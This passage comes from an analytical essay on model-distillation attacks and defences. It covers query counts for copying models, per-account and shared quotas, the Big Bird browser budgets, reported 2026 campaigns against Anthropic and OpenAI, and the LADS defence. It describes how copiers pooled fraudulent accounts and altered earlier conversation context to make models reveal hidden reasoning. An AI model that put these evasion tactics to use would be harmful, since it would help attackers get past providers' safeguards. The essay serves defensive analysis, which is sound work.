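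Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the threat of copying, because a copier with the right photographs could pay someone to label them. Copies trained on the true labels were about as accurate as copies trained on the model's answers. This argument is weaker for language models, because paying people to write long worked solutions costs much more than paying them to label photographs.

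The table compares query counts from these studies with a quota of 10,000 a day and the request limit of 4,000 a minute. It does not account for limits on tokens or spending.

| What the copier obtained | Source | Queries | At 10,000 a day | At 4,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, from probabilities | Tramèr and colleagues | 41 | first day | under 1 second |
| Logistic regression, from labels | Tramèr and colleagues | 2,050 | first day | 31 seconds |
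| Maths skill of a small language model | Nie and colleagues | 2,000 | first day | 30 seconds |
| Maths skill despite a defence, largest budget | Libon and colleagues | 20,924 | 2.1 days | 5 minutes |
| Photograph classifier, from generated images | Shafran and colleagues | 20 million | 5.5 years | 3.5 days |
| Final layer of ada | Carlini and colleagues | under 20 million | up to 5.5 years | up to 3.5 days |
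| Final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (estimate) | Carlini and colleagues | up to 400 million | up to 110 years | up to 69 days |

A language model's skill at a task is the most valuable target on this list, yet it takes among the fewest queries to copy. A quota that protects ada's final layer for years would still let someone copy the maths skill within a day. But each maths experiment covered only one narrow skill, and the 16 million exchanges with Claude suggest that copying a broad range of skills takes many more queries.

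A copier also tends to learn more from early queries than from later ones. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers. After 1,112 queries the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and after 11,125 on 99.96%. Under a quota of 1,112 queries a day, the copier would reach 98.2% agreement on the first day and need about nine more days to reach 99.96%. The delay formula gives the time to reach a chosen accuracy, so a provider that calculates it for a perfect copy will greatly overestimate how long the quota delays a useful one.

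Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed to extract other secrets. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues targeted a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries, or 80 days at 10,000 a day. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries, which would take about four days at the same rate, and reconstructed the faces from the copy without querying the original again.

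### Setting a quota from a leakage target

To derive a quota from a limit on leakage, a provider would first have to decide how good a copy it can tolerate. For example, it might accept a copy that recovers half of its model's advantage over the best freely available one. Let N* be the smallest number of answers with which any copier could exceed that limit, and L the number of days for which the model stays worth copying. The quota then has to satisfy

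$$q<\frac{N^*}{L}$$

If N* is 100,000 and L is 180, the copier must get no more than 555 answers a day, from all sources together.

The provider can estimate L from its release schedule, but N* is much harder to find. An attack that succeeds with 100,000 answers shows that N* is at most 100,000, but a better attack might need only 50,000. Experiments and Golowich and colleagues' theorem both give upper bounds on N*, while a safe quota requires a lower bound. Counting bits gives a lower bound for a narrow secret with a known number of possible values, but not for a general skill.

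In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues suggested applying differential privacy to a model's parameters, so that a query would not let anyone distinguish between models with very similar parameters. They left open how this would work and how large a budget it would need. The guarantee would also be weak against copying, since models with very similar parameters usually behave alike and any of them would meet a copier's needs.

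Without a theorem, the provider could measure how a copy improves with the number of answers, using the strongest attacks it knows. It would have to test the most informative questions rather than typical ones, and assume that the copier already has a capable model, good prompts and some way to check answers. The result would hold only for the API as tested, because a small change, such as letting customers write the first word of an answer, can make copying much easier. The result would also go out of date as freely available models improve and copiers need fewer answers to catch up.

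The quota must also leave enough answers for honest customers. The example above allows 555 answers a day, which a customer in the lowest tier for Claude Opus 5.5 can now request in about eight seconds.

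## Whose budget is charged when many accounts act together

The 555 answers a day in the last example have to cover everyone who might share answers with a copier. A differential privacy total must also count everyone's answers, because the guarantee applies to all the answers together, whoever received them. Providers instead set a quota for each customer or project, so a copier who spreads $N$ queries over $a$ accounts, each with a quota of $q$ a day, finishes in $N/(aq)$ days rather than $N/q$.

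Suppose a clinic lets each of 31 analysts ask once whether the same patient has diabetes. It replies by randomised response at epsilon 1, with fresh noise each time. Every analyst stays within a budget of 1 and gets a true answer 73.1% of the time. If they pool their answers and take a majority vote, they are right 99.7% of the time on the first day, which is as accurate as a month of daily reports from one phone. The total epsilon for the group is 31. LinkedIn's budgets for individual analysts avoid this problem only by assuming that analysts don't share their answers.

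The table shows how long it would take to collect 16 million answers, the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories.

| Accounts | Quota of 10,000 a day each | Quota of 100 a day each | Quota of 10 a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 years | 438 years | 4,380 years |
| 100 | 16 days | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| 24,000 | 1.6 hours | 6.7 days | 67 days |

A limit of ten answers a day would be too low for most paying customers, yet 24,000 accounts would still finish in just over two months. To keep that many accounts below 100,000 answers in total, the provider would have to limit each one to about four answers over its lifetime.

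Other per-account limits multiply in the same way. The lowest standard tier for Claude has a spending cap of $500 a month, so 24,000 such accounts could together spend $12 million a month. If a customer must solve harder puzzles as more information leaks to them, opening a new account makes the puzzles easy again.

### One budget for all customers

A provider could apply the stricter rule and charge answers to all accounts against a single budget. The limit would then hold no matter how many accounts a copier opened, but honest customers would soon use up the budget. One customer in the lowest tier for Claude Opus 5.5 can send 4,000 short requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day. Three such customers could use up a shared budget of 16 million answers in a day, even if none of them were trying to copy the model.

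A hostile customer could also use up the budget on purpose. Under a shared limit of 555 answers a day, whoever sent the first 555 requests after midnight would shut everyone else out until the next refill. Someone copying the model has a reason to do this anyway, because the answers provide training data for the copy.

Dividing the shared budget equally among accounts would still let a copier with many accounts take most of it. If 1,000 honest customers have one account each and a copier has 24,000, the copier gets 96% of the answers. The provider would have limited the total, but honest customers would be left with only 4% of it.

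### How a browser divides its budget

The same conflict arises when web browsers help advertisers find out which adverts lead to purchases. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to manage privacy budgets for Privacy-Preserving Attribution, a draft standard from the web standards body W3C that is meant to replace tracking across websites. The browser records which adverts its user has seen, and when the user buys something, it prepares an encrypted report that credits the relevant adverts. A separate service sums many people's reports and adds noise to the totals before advertisers see them.

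The browser keeps a budget for each site and each period, such as a week. Suppose someone sees adverts for the same shoes in two different weeks and later buys a pair for $60. The shop's query has an epsilon of 0.5 and allows for purchases of up to $100. Because the purchase is 60% of the maximum, the browser deducts 0.3 instead of 0.5 from the shop's budget for each of those two weeks. It deducts nothing for weeks in which the person saw no relevant advert. If a week has too little budget left, the browser leaves that week's adverts out of the report.

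These separate budgets have the same weakness as quotas for individual accounts. Domain names are cheap, so an attacker can run many sites, each with its own budget, and combine the data from them. The draft standard therefore adds a global budget, which limits the total privacy loss across all sites. But an attacker could use up that budget, either to get more data or to stop competitors from measuring their adverts.

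The W3C group considered making sites register with a trusted authority, but some companies objected that this would make the system less open. It also considered having browsers detect illegitimate use, which is hard to define for a system that nobody has used yet.

Big Bird keeps both per-site and global budgets and adds quotas that limit how much of the global budget particular activity can use. Suppose each site has a weekly budget of 1 and the global budget is 8. Without quotas, an attacker with eight domains could use the whole global budget, and honest sites would get empty reports about that week's adverts. If quotas limited the attacker to 2, honest sites would still have 6. Tholoniat and colleagues built the system into Firefox and tested it on data from the advertising company Criteo. Well-chosen quotas kept the reports useful to honest sites in normal conditions and protected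 them during attacks.

The design gives up some privacy to achieve this. The global budget has to be much larger than any site's own budget, or normal browsing would exhaust it. The guarantee against colluding sites is therefore much weaker than the guarantee against one site. Fixed quotas also reduce usefulness by leaving part of the global budget idle, so Big Bird processes requests in batches and gives spare capacity to requests that the quotas would have blocked. Honest sites under attack still get less useful reports, although the decline is gradual.

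A model provider could use this structure, with a limit for each customer and a much larger limit for all customers combined. But to stay inactive during normal use, the shared limit would have to exceed total normal traffic, and copying the model may need only a small fraction of that traffic. The browser's task is easier because each browser has its own global budget for one user's data, so an attack on one doesn't use up the budgets of the others, whereas every answer from a model draws on the same secret.

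In a browser, a fake site also depends on what the user does, because it causes privacy loss only if the user has visited both a page that showed an advert and a page that reports a purchase. By contrast, someone copying a model can open accounts and send queries without relying on anyone else.

### The campaigns of 2026

Most of the evidence that copiers pool accounts comes from companies that compete with them. In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would take ten seconds at the request limit of today's lowest standard tier, so only an extremely low quota would have affected a typical account. Use was uneven, however. Moonshot had hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each.

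The laboratories got access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If each model version had come with a full new budget, MiniMax would have received one at that point.

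Anthropic found these campaigns by looking for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. Any one of those prompts could have come from an ordinary customer. A per-account quota doesn't detect such connections because it counts each account's queries separately.

In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic named, of spreading their activity over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single firm sees the whole pattern. The agencies recommend that the providers, platforms and resellers compare records. A budget covering everyone who might share answers would need the same cooperation, at least among all the platforms that sell access to one model.

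Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

In October, Anthropic cited its September threat report for a narrower case, in which Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models. A campaign for a single skill needs fewer answers, so a limit on the total would be less likely to stop it.

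OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September 2026, concerns protected reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and OpenAI keeps hidden. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

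Anthropic gives more detail about how it identified the laboratories, saying that it traced accounts to particular researchers and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. It also uses the episode to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubts that distillation explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February account, he calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He takes the other two campaigns more seriously, estimating that they total 150 to 400 billion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's training sets. That much data could noticeably improve a model.

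Lambert still doesn't consider it a crucial factor. Turning another model's answers into useful training data is a research problem, and sometimes the answers make the model trained on them worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

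The agencies reach the opposite conclusion, calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Their advisory came out seven months later and covers more companies, and Lambert himself says it is hard to know how much use went undetected. But if he is right about reinforcement learning, a cap on answers would slow these laboratories less than you would expect from the token counts.

His estimate also shows how much pooling accounts can speed up collection. One account in the lowest tier for Claude Opus 5.5, writing at its full limit of 400,000 tokens a minute, would need 260 to 700 days to collect 150 to 400 billion tokens. Together, 24,000 such accounts would need 16 to 42 minutes, if they could all run at full speed and stay within their spending caps.

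### What reduced the harvest

Anthropic announced in October that distillers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers they collected.

Anthropic used several measures at once. One, described in its help page *Preserved thinking*, restricts what customers can do with the model's reasoning. The API sends the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program returns it with the next message so that the model has the full context. Some copiers altered the earlier conversation to make the model reveal what the encryption hid. The API now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed. This check applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but for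 most of the models concerned it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because new accounts were the most common source of abuse.

On some models, the encrypted reasoning also works only for the account that created it, or for a linked account such as another in the same organisation. This makes pooling harder, because a copier whose account is closed can't easily move its stored conversations to a new one. Ordinary answers are plain text, so copiers can still combine them.

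The Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes the other measures. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, so it could still block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

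Neither this report nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) shows how much each measure contributed. The restrictions on reasoning and the classifier probably account for most of the fall, since they act directly on the quantity Anthropic measured. Quotas seem to have contributed less, because the stricter limits apply only to accounts the company has already caught. The effect of account closures is harder to judge. They turn a renewable quota into a finite one, but two hours at the lowest tier's limits is enough for 480,000 requests or 48 million tokens of output.

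The number of accounts then depends on the cost of replacing each one. Suppose an account yields 670 answers before the provider closes it, and a new one costs $10 to set up. Collecting 16 million answers would require about 24,000 accounts and add about $240,000 to the bill. Faster detection or stricter identity checks would raise that cost, but neither would cap the total number of answers collected.

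A large fall in extracted reasoning doesn't imply an equally large fall in copied skill. According to 许, Anthropic tested this with models trained on records from Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student model's score before training, we can't tell what share of the gain the summaries preserved. But copiers who lose access to the full reasoning can still get a capable model.

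Radar Digital adds that the reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and that the company has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new measures together. Anthropic doesn't know how long the effect will last. It also gave up what 许 reports as meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, which a provider that does nothing would keep because distillers are paying customers.

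### Making extra accounts redundant

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that doesn't require the provider to know which accounts belong together. It uses the randomness in a model's answers, which software usually generates from a starting number called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed gives the same answer. Providers normally use a fresh seed for every request, so 50 accounts that ask the same question get 50 independent answers.

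In the simplest version of LADS, there are no prompts, and the seed depends only on how many requests an account has made. Every account's first request uses one seed, every account's second request uses another, and so on. A copier with 50 accounts therefore gets 50 copies of the same series of outputs. Each account still receives outputs with the normal probabilities, and its own outputs are independent of each other, so an honest customer with one account notices no difference. The provider generates the randomness with a secret key so that customers can't predict it.

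The version for real prompts groups those with similar meanings. The seed depends on the group and on how many times the account has asked a question from that group. If 50 accounts each ask for a solution to the same maths problem for the first time, they all get the same solution. One account that asks 50 times gets 50 independent solutions. The number of independent solutions therefore depends on how many times the busiest account asks, rather than on the total across all accounts.

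Diao and colleagues analyse the effect on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a copy does on new data than on the data it learned from. For $a$ accounts that each make $n$ requests, their upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{a\,n}}\ \text{ with normal sampling},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{ with the simple version of LADS}$$

Under LADS, the bound is about seven times larger with 50 accounts and about 155 times larger with 24,000. For the version with prompts, the result also depends on how varied the task's questions are.

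They tested the defence on image generation, with requests spread over 50 accounts, and on maths and programming. For the language tests, they trained three much smaller models on answers from Qwen3.5-397B. The copies did worse under LADS in both kinds of test, while the answers to individual accounts kept their normal quality. For images, they also tried mixing shared and independent randomness, which makes outputs more varied across accounts but weakens the defence.

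The protection therefore holds across pooled accounts mainly when they ask similar questions. If 24,000 accounts divide a large and varied set of prompts among themselves, they still receive 24,000 different sets of answers, because using the same seed doesn't make an answer about contract law redundant with one about chemistry. The defence is weaker against copiers who want a broad range of skills and have enough good prompts to avoid repetition.

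LADS also assumes that an honest user has one account. Colleagues who ask the same question from separate accounts, perhaps for a second opinion, would get the same answer. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping one count for all of an organisation's accounts. Anthropic already links such accounts for other purposes.

A privacy accountant could use the same idea in one special case. If every analyst asks the same questions in the same order and gets the same noisy answers, the group learns no more than one analyst would, so the total privacy loss is one analyst's loss instead of the sum. Sharing noise between different questions, however, can remove the protection entirely. Suppose a hospital adds the same noise to a count of 413 patients that includes a certain person and a count of 412 that leaves them out. If two analysts subtract one answer from the other, the noise cancels and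 they get exactly 1. LADS shares randomness between prompts that are similar but not identical, and it offers no privacy guarantee.

Finally, LADS does nothing against a copier who can get enough answers from one account. Diao and colleagues expect that having to send more requests from each account will expose copiers or slow them down. That is plausible for a campaign of 16 million exchanges, but copying one narrow skill, such as the maths that a small model passed on in 2,000 written solutions, may take only one account.
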